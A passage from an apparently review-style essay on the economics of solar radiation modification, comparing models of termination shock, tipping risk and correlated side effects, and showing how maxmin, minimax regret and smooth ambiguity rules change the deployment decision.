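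By 2415, the chance of tipping is 38% with emission cuts alone, 61% with SRM alone and about 6% with both. The best combined policy delays emission cuts by 30 to 40 years compared with cuts alone, and it roughly halves the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne. Heutel and colleagues published a much smaller drop of 15% in the carbon price.

SRM alone scores far better on welfare than emission cuts alone, despite the greater chance of tipping, because it keeps temperatures down for the first two centuries and delays the danger until a period that the model discounts heavily. The welfare score is therefore less reassuring if one gives more weight to people in the 2300s. The combined policy injects up to 35 TgS a year, about five times the average amounts in the recent climate simulations and well into the range where larger droplets reduce the cooling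 from each extra tonne.

Helwegen and colleagues also tried a more cautious scenario, in which SRM is unavailable until 2055, has a 30% chance of ever becoming available, and causes extra damage if it fails early. The prospect of SRM then has almost no effect on present policy. The best emission cut in the first decade is 17%, compared with 18% if SRM is never an option. Their results support keeping SRM open as an option through research, but give little support to easing emission cuts in the hope that it will work.

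### If SRM stops

The early models of optimal SRM left out termination shock, the rebound in temperature after a sudden stop. Moreno-Cruz and Keith say that their two-period model cannot represent it. Goes, Tuana and Keller (2011) centred their analysis on it. They compared two policies starting in 2015. One was the best programme of emission cuts without SRM, and the other used SRM to offset all the extra warming from greenhouse gases, with no emission cuts. The SRM programme had a probability *p* of stopping for good after 50 years, and otherwise continued indefinitely.

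Their damage function depends on how fast the temperature changes as well as how high it goes, so a sudden stop is costly. They averaged the results over 6,300 equally likely combinations of climate sensitivity, climate damage and the cost of emission cuts. Replacing emission cuts with SRM has an expected utility of

p × EU(stopped) + (1 − p) × EU(continued)

Setting this equal to the expected utility of emission cuts gives the break-even probability,

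p* = [EU(continued) − EU(cuts)] / [EU(continued) − EU(stopped)]

The numerator is the advantage SRM has over emission cuts if SRM never stops. The denominator is the loss from stopping. If *p* is greater than *p\**, emission cuts are better.

Bickel and Agrawal (2012), in *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, rebuilt the model and got very similar results. Even with no side effects, SRM failed the test if the chance of a stop was above about 15%. With no chance of a stop, it failed if the side effects of offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide cost more than 0.74% of world output (Goes, Tuana and Keller had found 0.60%). Bickel and Agrawal objected to the choice the planner faced. They asked why a society able to cut emissions in 2015 could not do so in 2065, after its SRM programme had collapsed, and why a war that ended SRM would leave a climate treaty intact. They then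 changed one assumption at a time.

| Version of the test | When SRM passes |
|---|---|
| Original test: SRM replaces emission cuts | Chance of a stop below 15%, with no side effects |
| Emission cuts begin after a stop | Chance of a stop below 89%, with no side effects |
| Emission cuts are as likely to collapse as SRM | Any chance of a stop, if side effects cost less than 0.11% of output |
| A modest amount of SRM (1 watt per square metre) added to emission cuts | Any chance of a stop, if side effects cost less than 0.7% of output |
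| SRM added to a policy of no emission cuts | Almost all the combinations tested |

Their objection is a persuasive criticism of the original comparison. The denominator of *p\** shrinks if society can respond to a stop, and the numerator grows if the alternative to SRM is worse than the best possible programme of emission cuts. The discount rate also matters, because with the standard DICE rate, SRM could replace emission cuts even if it were certain to stop, provided side effects cost less than 0.5% of output.

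However, the "wide range" in which SRM passes is limited by the side effects Bickel and Agrawal tested, which cost at most 2% of output for offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide. The central assumptions of Emmerling and Tavoni and of Heutel and colleagues are around 3%. At that level, SRM would fail the original test even with no chance of a stop. How damage grows with the amount of SRM matters as much as its size. If side effects cost 3% of output for offsetting a full doubling, or 3.7 watts per square metre, then offsetting 1 watt per square metre costs 0.8% if damage rises in proportion, as Goes, Tuana and Keller assumed, but 0.2% if it rises with the square, as Heutel and colleagues assumed.

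### Rapid warming as a trigger for catastrophe

A more recent analysis is much less favourable to SRM. Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, argue that rapid warming could itself push the climate past a tipping point. They write the share of world output lost as

loss = a₁ΔT² + ω × a₂ΔT⁴

The first term is ordinary climate damage. The second is damage from a catastrophe, set at 25% of world output if warming has reached 3°C. The probability of the catastrophe, ω, depends on how fast the planet warms compared with a "safe" rate of 0.015°C a year. It is about 2% at six times the safe rate, 50% at eight times and 98% at ten times. Once ω has risen, it does not fall this century, even if the warming slows.

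SRM then has a fixed chance *p* of failing permanently in each year. The probability that it fails in year *t* is p(1 − p)^(t−1), and the expected loss is the average loss over all possible failure dates, weighted by these probabilities. Even a small yearly chance adds up over a century, with 1% a year giving a 63% chance of failure and 0.5% a year giving 39%.

Estrada and colleagues first compared SRM with no action in a future of very high emissions, where SRM would be masking more than 2°C of warming by 2100. If the masked warming returns quickly after a failure, SRM reduces the expected loss only when the chance of failure is below about 0.5% a year. If operators can spread the return over 20 years, the limit rises to 4.5%. Losses are greatest when the chance of failure is about 3% a year. They are lower above that because the programme tends to fail early, before it is masking much warming.

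Emission cuts make SRM much safer in this model. If the world starts cutting emissions in 2030 and SRM removes only the remaining excess warming, SRM is beneficial for most combinations of failure rate and phase-out time, unless the masked warming returns in less than five years. If the cuts start in 2050, SRM is usually beneficial only if the phase-out lasts more than 13 years. With early emission cuts, SRM made matters worse in about 10% of the combinations tested when it provided 0.3°C of cooling, and in 59% when it provided 2°C. These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose, so they are useful only for comparing policies.

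Estrada and colleagues draw a political conclusion from this that is not in their equations. They argue that governments are most likely to turn to SRM after failing to cooperate on emissions, and that such governments would probably struggle to run SRM reliably for a century. They therefore treat *p* as fixed and do not let better management reduce it. Parker and Irvine (2018), whom they cite, are more optimistic and argue that safeguards could make the risk of termination manageable. An operator who resumed flights within a few months, before most of the droplets had fallen out, could avoid much of the rebound. The model used by Estrada and colleagues excludes this possibility because it treats every failure as permanent.

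Resuming flights would be hardest after the kind of event described in *Double catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013), in which the collapse of society stops the injections and rapid warming then hits people already struggling to survive. The stopping test of Goes, Tuana and Keller and the model of Estrada and colleagues assign the same harm to a given amount of warming whether or not a disaster caused the stop. Both could therefore understate the loss in such a case, even if their probability of a stop were correct.

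### Why the results differ

The stopping probabilities in these studies are assumptions, and the researchers chose very different ones.

| Study | Chance of a stop | What follows a stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes, Tuana and Keller | One possible stop, after 50 years | No emission cuts | SRM cannot replace emission cuts if the chance is above about 15% (Bickel and Agrawal's replication) |
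| Bickel and Agrawal | Same | Emission cuts begin | The limit rises to 89% |
| Helwegen and colleagues | 20% over 400 years, or about 0.06% a year | Larger emission cuts | SRM with emission cuts greatly raises welfare |
| Estrada and colleagues | 0 to 10% a year | Possible lasting catastrophe | Without emission cuts, SRM reduces losses only below 0.5% a year, or 4.5% with a slow phase-out |

Part of the disagreement disappears once the probabilities are in the same units. A 15% chance of a stop within 50 years is about 0.3% a year, close to the 0.5% limit in Estrada and colleagues' model. Helwegen and colleagues got a favourable result partly because they assumed a failure rate far below both limits and, in their main scenarios, no damage from a failure beyond the warming that follows it.

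Bickel and Agrawal still disagree with Estrada and colleagues about whether SRM would help a world that does not cut emissions at all. Bickel and Agrawal found that it almost always would, even if it later stopped, while Estrada and colleagues found that it would help only if failure were very unlikely or the phase-out slow. The results differ mainly because the damage from rapid warming lasts longer in Estrada and colleagues' model. In Bickel and Agrawal's model, stopping SRM pushes damage to just over 6% of output, but damage then falls back to where it would have been without SRM, and the benefit of the earlier decades of cooling outweighs this temporary spike. In Estrada and colleagues' model, the catastrophe lasts for the rest of the century. In one example, where SRM stops in 2050 and the masked warming returns over 15 years, the total discounted loss is more than four times the loss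 with no SRM.

Economics cannot settle which of these is closer to the truth, because the answer depends on whether ice sheets, ocean currents and ecosystems respond to the speed of warming as well as its size, and on whether they recover. Estrada and colleagues describe their calibration as speculative and their numbers as illustrative. Their model penalizes stopping SRM heavily but otherwise favors SRM, because it includes no cost for side effects.

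Researchers agree more about using small amounts of SRM alongside deep emission cuts. This combination does well in all three models that tested it (Bickel and Agrawal, Helwegen and colleagues, and Estrada and colleagues), at least when side effects are moderate. The disagreement is mostly about using SRM to replace emission cuts.

### What a single distribution hides

Every result above depends on assumed probabilities. In Moreno-Cruz and Keith's model, the 10% chance of a climate sensitivity of 8.5°C accounts for more than half of the expected loss from warming. There is no agreed probability for sensitivities this high, but a 10% chance is high by current standards, since the IPCC's "very likely" range ends at 5°C. If the chance were 1%, the expected saving from SRM in the simplified example would drop from 2.6% of output to about 1%.

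The damage function is just as uncertain at the extremes. If damage rises with the square of warming, 6°C of warming reduces output by about 6%. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a function in which it reduces output by 50%. His work on catastrophic "tails" showed that rare, extreme outcomes can dominate an expected value, and nobody has data on them. SRM looks like excellent insurance if warming has such a tail and SRM's side effects do not. When Moreno-Cruz and Keith treated side effects as uncertain, they capped the worst ones at the average damage from climate change, and the cap keeps the loss small in the unlucky case. SRM would offer much weaker protection if its side effects also had an extreme tail.

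Some choices of distribution matter less. In their working paper, Heutel and colleagues tried several distributions for climate sensitivity, and the best policy hardly changed. The amount of SRM in that policy was far more sensitive to the damage SRM causes, the quantity with the least evidence behind it.

Moreno-Cruz and Keith use 50:50 odds on side effects to represent having no information about whether SRM does more or less harm than climate change. Their planner would act the same way if long experience had shown the odds to be 50:50. A single distribution cannot express this difference between ignorance and known odds, which Ellsberg illustrated with two urns. It also omits any link between the unknowns unless the modeller adds one. Moreno-Cruz and Keith treat climate sensitivity and side effects as independent. If the two tended to be high together, SRM would do the most harm when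 climate sensitivity is high, which is the case that makes it valuable as insurance.

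## Correlation between climate damage and side effects

If severe side effects tend to accompany severe climate damage, SRM could make the worst outcomes worse even while it lowers the average loss. Zeckhauser and Wagner nevertheless argue that a positive correlation between the two uncertainties makes SRM more attractive.

### The variance with and without SRM

Let C be the loss from climate change without SRM and S the loss from side effects, both uncertain. If SRM removes a share *e* of the climate loss, the total loss with SRM is

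L = (1 − e)C + S

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely a loss is spread. Let *c* and *s* be the distances of C and S from their own means. The distance of L from its mean is then (1 − e)c + s, and its square is

(1 − e)²c² + s² + 2(1 − e)cs

The average of *c*² is Var(C), and the average of *s*² is Var(S). The average of *cs* equals ρ × sd(C) × sd(S), where sd is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and ρ is the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Therefore

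Var(L) = (1 − e)²Var(C) + Var(S) + 2(1 − e)ρ × sd(C) × sd(S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 10 or 2, S is 6 or 0, all with even chances, and SRM removes half of the climate loss. The total loss with SRM is then:

| | Severe side effects (S = 6) | No side effects (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe climate damage (C = 10) | 11 | 5 |
| Mild climate damage (C = 2) | 7 | 1 |

The expected loss is 6 with or without SRM. The variance is 16 without SRM and 4 + 9 + 12ρ, or 13 + 12ρ, with it, where ρ is the correlation between climate damage and side effects. SRM therefore lowers the variance only if ρ is below 0.25. If severe side effects always accompany severe climate damage (ρ = 1), the loss is 11 or 1 and the variance rises to 25. If they never do (ρ = −1), the loss is 5 or 7 and the variance falls to 1.

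Variance is an incomplete measure of risk because it counts good surprises as well as bad ones. With independent harms (ρ = 0), SRM lowers the variance from 16 to 13 but creates a 25% chance of losing 11, which is more than the largest possible loss without it. A planner who cared only about the worst case would reject SRM here.

Whether SRM raises or lowers the variance depends on the sizes of the two uncertainties as well as their correlation. If sd(S) is less than e × sd(C), SRM lowers the variance even at ρ = 1. In the example, this threshold is 2, and if sd(S) is above 6, SRM raises the variance at every ρ. The example's sd(S) is 3, which is between these limits, so the direction of the change depends on ρ.

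### Zeckhauser and Wagner's claim

Zeckhauser and Wagner conclude that greater uncertainty about the damage from SRM makes SRM more appealing "on an expected value basis". One reason they give is a "strongly positive correlation" between uncertainty about SRM and uncertainty about climate change. They also speculate that uncertainty about climate change will matter much more than uncertainty about SRM. They omit the model behind their conclusion from the brief because it is "too technical to describe here".

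The formulas above do not support the claim. The expected loss with SRM is (1 − e) times the mean of C, plus the mean of S, so neither the spread of S nor the correlation affects it. The variance depends on both, but a wider spread of S raises it whenever ρ is zero or positive, which counts against the claim. If side effects in the example were −1 (a small benefit) or 7 instead of 0 or 6, their mean would still be 3, but SRM would lower the variance only if ρ were below −0.25.

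A fuller account of the model appears in workshop slides by Zeckhauser and Wagner, *Uncertainty, Ignorance and Solar Geoengineering*. The planner chooses an injection *s₁* for an experimental period, learns something about side effects, and then chooses an injection *s₂* for a second period. Climate damage rises with the square of the remaining warming. The damage from SRM is

a × b × s^k

with *a* = 0.001 and *k* = 3/2 in their example. The uncertain part is *b*, which lies between 0 and 1. At first its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation about 0.22. In their example of learning, these fall to about 0.31 and 0.08.

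Version 0.1 of the model has no uncertainty about climate damage, so side effects have nothing to correlate with. It also leaves out emission cuts and risk aversion. The first listed result is that greater SRM risk leads to a lower *s₁*, the opposite of what the claim would suggest. Even this result is hard to interpret, because it is unclear from the slides whether "greater risk" means a higher mean or a wider spread. Damage is proportional to *b* and the planner is risk-neutral, so only the mean of *b* matters within a period. The slides end with the same claim about correlation as the brief, but the claim does not follow from the model presented, since learning about climate damage is still on the list of next steps.

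Correlation can still undermine the argument when the planner learns more before deciding. Suppose the planner in the worked example learns both C and S before deciding, and uses SRM only when it reduces the loss. She then declines it whenever side effects are severe, and her expected loss is 4.5 + ρ. If side effects were certain to cost 3, her expected loss would be 5. Uncertainty about side effects makes SRM more attractive only if ρ is below 0.5. The gain comes from being able to decline SRM, and a positive correlation reduces that gain.

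### Three meanings of correlation

The claim makes more sense if "correlation" does not mean ρ. Three different relationships go by that name:

- The two uncertainties may be large together. Scientists who know little about one may know little about the other.
- The two harms may occur together. This is what ρ measures.
- Errors in cooling may track errors in warming. If the climate responds more strongly to greenhouse gases than expected, it may also respond more strongly to reflected sunlight.

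Climate damage and the side effects of solar radiation modification can both be very uncertain without being correlated. Similarly, a forecaster may be very unsure whether it will rain tomorrow in Paris or in Tokyo, but rain in one city doesn't make rain in the other more likely.

Zeckhauser and Wagner write of correlation between uncertainties, which fits the first meaning best. In *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018), the two economists argue that surprises should make people less confident in their understanding of the climate. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its "likely" range for climate sensitivity from 2°C to 1.5°C. They say that this change, though apparently good news, also signalled wider uncertainty, which could raise the expected cost of climate change because damage rises faster than temperature.

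One can build an argument for SRM from these points, although it appears in neither the brief nor the slides. Suppose that evidence of poor scientific understanding widens the ranges of possible warming and possible side effects but leaves the average side-effect loss unchanged. Suppose also that climate damage equals the square of the warming. The table compares two kinds of SRM before subtracting side-effect losses.

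| Possible warming, with even chances | Expected damage without SRM | Saving if SRM removes half the warming | Saving if SRM removes 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C for certain | 9 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 2°C or 4°C | 10 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| 1°C or 5°C | 13 | 9.75 | 6.75 |

Under this reconstruction, greater uncertainty makes SRM more attractive in expected value only if SRM cools more when warming is greater. A fixed 1.5°C of cooling lowers both possible temperatures equally, so the gap between them stays the same. The argument therefore works only if errors in cooling and warming go in the same direction, and if the two uncertainties also grow together.

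Even then, the extra benefit comes entirely from uncertainty about the climate. Uncertainty about SRM can be a sign of wider ignorance, but it does not itself add to the benefit. If scientists became less sure only about ozone loss, for example, the benefit would not change. The reconstruction would also weaken if side-effect damage, like climate damage, rose faster than the underlying disturbance, because uncertainty would then raise the average loss from side effects too.

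### Does cooling track warming?

The best direct evidence comes from Ricke, Rowlands and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of stratospheric solar-radiation management as a function of climate sensitivity*. They varied the uncertain physical settings of one climate model to produce 43 versions, all reasonably consistent with the temperature changes of the previous 50 years. Without SRM, the standard version warmed by 2.1°C between 2000 and 2050, and the most sensitive by 4.1°C. They then ran every version with several levels of SRM.

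The amount of SRM that brought regions closest to their climate in 2000 hardly depended on how sensitive the model version was. Versions that responded strongly to greenhouse gases generally responded about as strongly to reflected sunlight. In the most sensitive versions, SRM slowed regional temperature change by more than 90% and rainfall change by more than 50%.

After SRM, the remaining regional changes in rainfall were larger in the more sensitive model versions, mainly because of greater drying. This suggests a positive ρ, meaning side effects are worse in the worlds that warming would have harmed most. However, the remaining changes were a smaller fraction of those that would have occurred without SRM, so SRM also did more good in those worlds.

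The variance formula leaves out this second effect because it keeps *e* fixed. Suppose SRM removes 55% of the loss in the severe climate case and 25% in the mild one. It still removes 3 on average, but the remaining climate loss is now 4.5 in the severe case and 1.5 in the mild one, with a variance of 2.25 instead of 4. The total variance becomes 11.25 + 9ρ, and SRM lowers it whenever ρ is below about 0.53. If SRM works even modestly better when warming is worse, that can offset a fair amount of correlation between the harms.

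Ricke and colleagues set the optical depth of the droplet layer directly, so their result covers only one of the two parts of cooling efficacy, which is how much a given layer cools the planet. The other part, how much sulphur it takes to create the layer, depends on droplet growth, and there is no obvious reason why errors in estimating that growth would correlate with climate sensitivity. Their model versions also share one basic model, and they did not treat the 43 results as a probability distribution.

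Past air pollution might provide another link. Sulphate pollution has hidden some of the warming from greenhouse gases. If sulphate cools more than scientists believe, the hidden warming is larger, and climate sensitivity must be higher to explain the temperature record. SRM would then be more effective if the need for it was greater. But much of the cooling from pollution comes from its effect on low clouds, so that cooling is weak evidence of how much droplets in the stratosphere would cool.

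Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, indicate how valuable the hedge could be. In their version of DICE, learning the true climate sensitivity in 2020 would be worth about $18 trillion without SRM but only about $6 trillion with it, because SRM limits the damage if sensitivity turns out to be high. They fixed the effectiveness of SRM at its median value for this calculation, but acknowledge that the two uncertainties interact in reality. They also set direct side effects and operating costs at 0.1% of world output for each watt per square metre offset, and with S this small and certain, SRM is almost bound to be a hedge.

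### What could link the harms

The simplest reason for a positive ρ is that a more sensitive climate needs more SRM to stay below a given temperature. This does not contradict Ricke and colleagues, who considered regions returning to the climate of 2000, because cancelling all the energy that greenhouse gases have added since a given date takes the same amount of SRM whatever the sensitivity. Holding the planet at 2°C above pre-industrial levels takes more SRM when sensitivity is higher. If greenhouse gases trap an extra 4.5 watts per square metre, SRM must offset about 2.0 of them at a climate sensitivity of 3°C and about 3.0 at 5°C.

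*Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (2019) uses a damage function for side effects that rises with the square of the amount offset, reaching 2.2% of world output for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 2.2% is an assumption, chosen to match the damage from the warming itself. With that function, the higher sensitivity would raise the cost of side effects from about 0.7% to 1.5% of output. The planner also partly controls this cause of correlation, since she could inject less and accept more warming.

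Termination shock also links side effects to climate damage. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) compares SRM to a put option, a financial contract that limits its owner's losses. In the paper's model, SRM begins when warming reaches 2°C, at about 512 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and prevents any further warming. As carbon dioxide accumulates, SRM prevents more damage but also masks more warming, so stopping it would do more harm. At 800 parts per million, SRM masks about 1.5°C of warming, and stopping it would permanently reduce the economy's productivity by 12.5%, on top of the damage from the returning heat.

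In their main case, where SRM has a 0.5% chance of stopping each year, it still raises welfare, partly because the world gets decades of cooling before the masked warming becomes large. SRM can lower welfare if stops are much more likely and already cause large losses at moderate levels of carbon dioxide. Their main case also leaves out side effects that occur while SRM is running, and they say these would make it less attractive. If larger injections caused harm that forced operators to stop, side effects, termination and severe warming could all occur together.

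Climate damage and SRM's side effects could also be correlated because both depend on how vulnerable people are. If farms turned out to be more vulnerable to drought than economists expect, losses from both warming and rainfall changes under SRM would be higher. Harding and colleagues treat the regional changes that SRM fails to correct, or makes worse, as part of ordinary climate damage. In their model, SRM can remove between 45% and 99% of global climate damage, depending on how closely the regional pattern of its effects opposes that of greenhouse gases.

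Other causes would make ρ negative, because side effects can be beneficial, and most so when climate damage is worst. SRM reduces rainfall, which would help regions where warming brings floods. If the Atlantic overturning circulation is fragile, unchecked warming could do great damage, and well-placed injections might help protect the circulation. Ozone chemistry gives little reason to expect a correlation in either direction for a fixed injection, because the chemistry depends mainly on the droplets and on how much chlorine and bromine remain in the air.

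None of these studies estimates ρ, and the causes differ in strength between regions and kinds of harm. An adviser might be able to say only that ρ lies between, for example, −0.2 and 0.6. In the original worked example, the variance with SRM would then lie between 10.6 and 20.2, compared with 16 without it, so the adviser could not tell the government whether SRM would reduce or increase its risk.

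## How ambiguity aversion changes the deployment decision

An adviser who does not know how climate damage and SRM's side effects are related can still list the possibilities: both could be severe, only one, or neither. The planner then needs a rule for choosing between actions when rival models give different results and nobody knows which is right. Three such rules are maxmin expected utility, minimax regret and the smooth ambiguity model. They can lead to different decisions about SRM, and ambiguity aversion can strengthen or weaken the case for deploying it.

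### What each rule asks of the planner

Here a *model* is anything that gives probabilities for the outcomes of each action. A planner who knew that model *m* was correct would face only risk, and could calculate the expected utility EUₘ(a) of each action *a*. The ambiguity is about which model is correct.

*Maxmin expected utility* chooses the action with the largest value of

minₘ EUₘ(a)

The planner works out how each action would do under the model that is worst for it, and picks the action whose worst result is best. She needs a list of models but doesn't have to judge how likely each one is. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, the working-paper version of their review, point out that the rule gives every model on the list equal status and then bases the decision only on the worst. It cannot represent mild ambiguity aversion, and one far-fetched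 model can determine the choice.

*Minimax regret* compares each action with the best one in hindsight. The regret of action *a* under model *m* is

Rₘ(a) = maxₐ′ EUₘ(a′) − EUₘ(a)

where *a′* runs over all the available actions. The planner chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. This rule needs no probabilities for the models either, but the planner must be able to say how much better one result is than another, where the simplest form of maxmin needs only a ranking. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review, describes maxmin decisions as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

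The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, chooses the action with the largest value of

V(a) = Σ wₘ × φ(EUₘ(a))

The weights *wₘ* add up to one and represent how credible the planner finds each model. The function φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with the weights as probabilities. If φ rises more and more slowly, a gain counts for more under a model in which she expects to do badly, which makes her ambiguity-averse. As this curvature increases, the rule approaches maxmin.

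The smooth model requires the most input from the planner, who must supply both the weights and φ. But it separates her beliefs from her ambiguity aversion, and it lets her give an implausible model a small weight instead of having to include or exclude it.

### One example, three answers

In the worked example on correlation, the loss from climate change is 10 or 2 without SRM, the loss from side effects is 6 or 0, and SRM halves the climate loss. There, the combinations were outcomes with known probabilities. Here we treat each combination as a rival model of the world and set utility equal to minus the loss.

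| Model | Loss without SRM | Loss with SRM | Benefit of SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe climate damage, severe side effects | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Severe climate damage, no side effects | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Mild climate damage, severe side effects | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Mild climate damage, no side effects | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose experts have ruled out all but two models, and that severe side effects come with severe climate damage. The loss is then 10 or 2 without SRM and 11 or 1 with it. SRM fails the maxmin test because it raises the worst-case loss from 10 to 11. If severe side effects come with mild climate damage instead, the loss with SRM is 5 or 7, and SRM passes because it lowers the worst-case loss from 10 to 7.

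Minimax regret ranks using SRM and not using it equally in both cases. When the harms are either both severe or both mild, the planner's maximum regret is 1 for using SRM (if both are severe) and 1 for not using it (if both are mild). When one harm is severe and the other mild, the maximum regret is 5 for either choice.

If the experts cannot rule out any of the four models, a planner using maxmin again rejects SRM because it could lead to a loss of 11. A planner using a smooth rule may accept it. If she weights the models equally and φ is minus the square of the loss, she chooses the option with the lowest average squared loss. That average is 52 without SRM and 49 with it, so she accepts SRM.

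| Models not ruled out | Worst loss, without and with SRM | Largest regret, without and with SRM | Average squared loss, without and with SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms come together | 10 and 11 | 1 and 1 | 52 and 61 |
| Harms come apart | 10 and 7 | 5 and 5 | 52 and 37 |
| All four | 10 and 11 | 5 and 5 | 52 and 49 |

The average loss is 6 in every row, with or without SRM, so an ambiguity-neutral planner with equal weights would be indifferent. Any preference under maxmin or the smooth rule therefore comes from ambiguity aversion alone.

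An indifferent planner can come to support SRM when she is moderately averse to ambiguity but oppose it when she is extremely averse. In the four-model case, replacing the square of the loss with a higher power makes the planner more ambiguity-averse. She still accepts SRM at the sixth power but rejects it at the seventh, because the possible loss of 11 then outweighs everything else. Reports that ambiguity aversion favours or opposes SRM are therefore incomplete without the degree of aversion.

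Minimax regret gives ties here because it depends only on how much difference SRM makes, not on how badly off the world is. With two actions and two models, one favouring each action, it always leads to the same choice as giving the models equal probability. If the damage from severe side effects is 5.8 instead of 6, the rule favours SRM in all three rows of the table, and if the damage is 6.2, it rejects SRM in all three. The correlation that determines the choice under maxmin has no effect under minimax regret.

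The rule also lets an option the planner rejects change her choice between the others, which is awkward. Suppose side effects are severe only when climate damage is mild, and someone proposes a programme 20% larger, with a loss of 4 if climate damage is severe and 8 if it is mild. The largest regret from doing nothing rises to 6, while the original programme's stays at 5 and the larger programme's is 6. The larger proposal therefore breaks the tie between doing nothing and the original programme, and the planner chooses the original.

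These models each predict a single loss, but the rules also work when each model is a full probability distribution. The adviser who could say only that the correlation ρ lies between −0.2 and 0.6 has such a set of models, one for each value of ρ. The expected loss is 6 in all of them, so a planner who cares only about expected loss is indifferent under every rule. Suppose she also dislikes ordinary risk, and her utility falls with the square of the loss. The expected squared loss is 52 without SRM and 49 + 12ρ with it, which ranges from 46.6 to 56.2. Under maxmin she rejects SRM, because its worst case of 56.2 exceeds 52. Under minimax regret she accepts it, because her largest possible regret is 4.2 with SRM and 5.4 without. Two careful planners with the same evidence and attitude to risk would therefore disagree if one used maxmin and the other used minimax regret.

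### The condition behind the answers

The smooth model shows why ambiguity aversion can push in either direction. Let *g* be the size of the SRM programme, from 0 for none to 1 for the full programme in the example. The planner maximizes

V(g) = Σ wₘ × φ(EUₘ(g))

At the best intermediate size, a little more SRM makes no difference to V, so the derivative is zero:

Σ wₘ × φ′(EUₘ) × EUₘ′ = 0

Here EUₘ′ is the gain from slightly more SRM if model *m* is correct, and φ′ is the slope of φ. Dividing by the sum of all the wₙφ′(EUₙ) gives

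Σ ŵₘ × EUₘ′ = 0, where ŵₘ = wₘφ′(EUₘ) / Σ wₙφ′(EUₙ)

This is the condition an ordinary expected-utility planner would use, except that adjusted weights ŵₘ replace the original ones. For an ambiguity-averse planner, φ is steeper at low utility, so the adjustment moves weight towards models with low welfare.

With the squared-loss rule, the slope of φ is proportional to the loss, so two models with equal original weights and losses of 10 and 2 before any SRM get adjusted weights of 5/6 and 1/6. If the harms from warming and from SRM are large in the same model, SRM's benefit is −1 in the heavily weighted model and 1 in the other, for a weighted benefit of −0.67. If the two harms are large in different models, the benefit is 5 in the heavily weighted model and −5 in the other, for a weighted benefit of 3.33.

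The general result comes from splitting the average of a product into the product of the averages plus a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

Σ wₘφ′(EUₘ)EUₘ′ = avg(φ′) × avg(EU′) + cov(φ′, EU′)

An ambiguity-neutral planner stops where avg(EU′) is zero. At that point only the covariance remains. It is positive if SRM does most good in the models where welfare is low, and then an ambiguity-averse planner wants more SRM than a neutral one. It is negative if SRM does most harm in those models, and then she wants less. (This assumes diminishing returns to SRM in every model.)

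For the first small amount of SRM, the condition takes a simple form under the squared-loss rule. Welfare is low where the climate loss C is high, and the benefit of SRM is eC − S, where *e* is the share of the climate loss that the full programme removes and S is the loss from its side effects. The covariance of C with that benefit is

e × Var(C) − ρ × sd(C) × sd(S)

which is positive if ρ is below e × sd(C) / sd(S). In the example this limit is 2/3. The full programme reduced the variance only if ρ was below 0.25. Between those values, an ambiguity-averse planner would use some SRM even though she would prefer none to the full programme.

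So far the choice has been between the full programme and none, but a government can also choose the programme's size, *g*. If cooling and side effects both grow in proportion to *g*, the rules give the following shares of the full programme.

| Models not ruled out | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Smooth rule (squared loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms come together | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Harms come apart | 80% | 50% | 80% |
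| All four | 0% | 50% | 62% |

When one harm is high under the model where the other is low, deploying 80% of the full SRM programme makes the loss exactly 6 under both models, which removes the ambiguity. Minimax regret always picks half of the full programme. The smooth rule picks 68% if the weights on the four models imply a correlation of −0.2 between the harms, and 14% if they imply 0.6. An adviser who can only place the correlation within that range could therefore recommend some SRM to this planner, but couldn't say whether the full programme was a good idea.

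That conclusion depends on the example's assumption that SRM neither raises nor lowers the average loss. If side effects do more harm on average than the cooling prevents, even the first small amount of SRM is justified only if it reduces ambiguity enough to outweigh the added average loss.

### The same condition for emission cuts

Economists worked out this condition for emission cuts, where the evidence is better. In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012) proved that any increase in ambiguity aversion raises the best level of cuts if, at every level, extra cuts help more in models with lower expected utility, and lowers it if they help less in those models. The theorem covers any increase in aversion, whereas the covariance argument applies only to the difference between an averse planner and a neutral one.

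The proof is short. Order the models from lowest to highest expected utility. At the old optimum, the terms tₘ = wₘφ′(EUₘ)EUₘ′ add up to zero, where EUₘ′ is now the gain from slightly larger cuts. Since cuts help more in the low-utility models, the terms are positive up to some point in the order and negative after it. Greater aversion multiplies each term by a factor rₘ that gets smaller as expected utility rises. If r* is the factor at the point where the sign changes, then

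Σ rₘtₘ = Σ (rₘ − r*)tₘ + r* × Σ tₘ

The last sum is zero. In the sum before it, rₘ − r* and tₘ are both positive for the low-utility models and both negative for the others, so every product is positive or zero. Starting from the old optimum, slightly larger cuts therefore raise welfare, and with diminishing returns the new optimal cuts must be larger.

Millner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two models. In the first, the climate does not respond to emissions, so cuts cost money and achieve nothing. In the second, it does respond, and cuts make a bad outcome less likely. Expected utility is lower in the second model, where cuts help, so ambiguity aversion leads to larger cuts.

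Ambiguity aversion can also lead to smaller emissions cuts. *Ambiguity and climate policy*, an earlier version of the paper by Millner, Dietz and Heal, explains that the direction of the effect depends on whether cuts do the most or the least good when consumption is low. If the planner is unsure how expensive cuts are, welfare is lowest in the models where they are most expensive, which are also the models where cutting further does the least good. A planner averse to this kind of ambiguity therefore cuts less.

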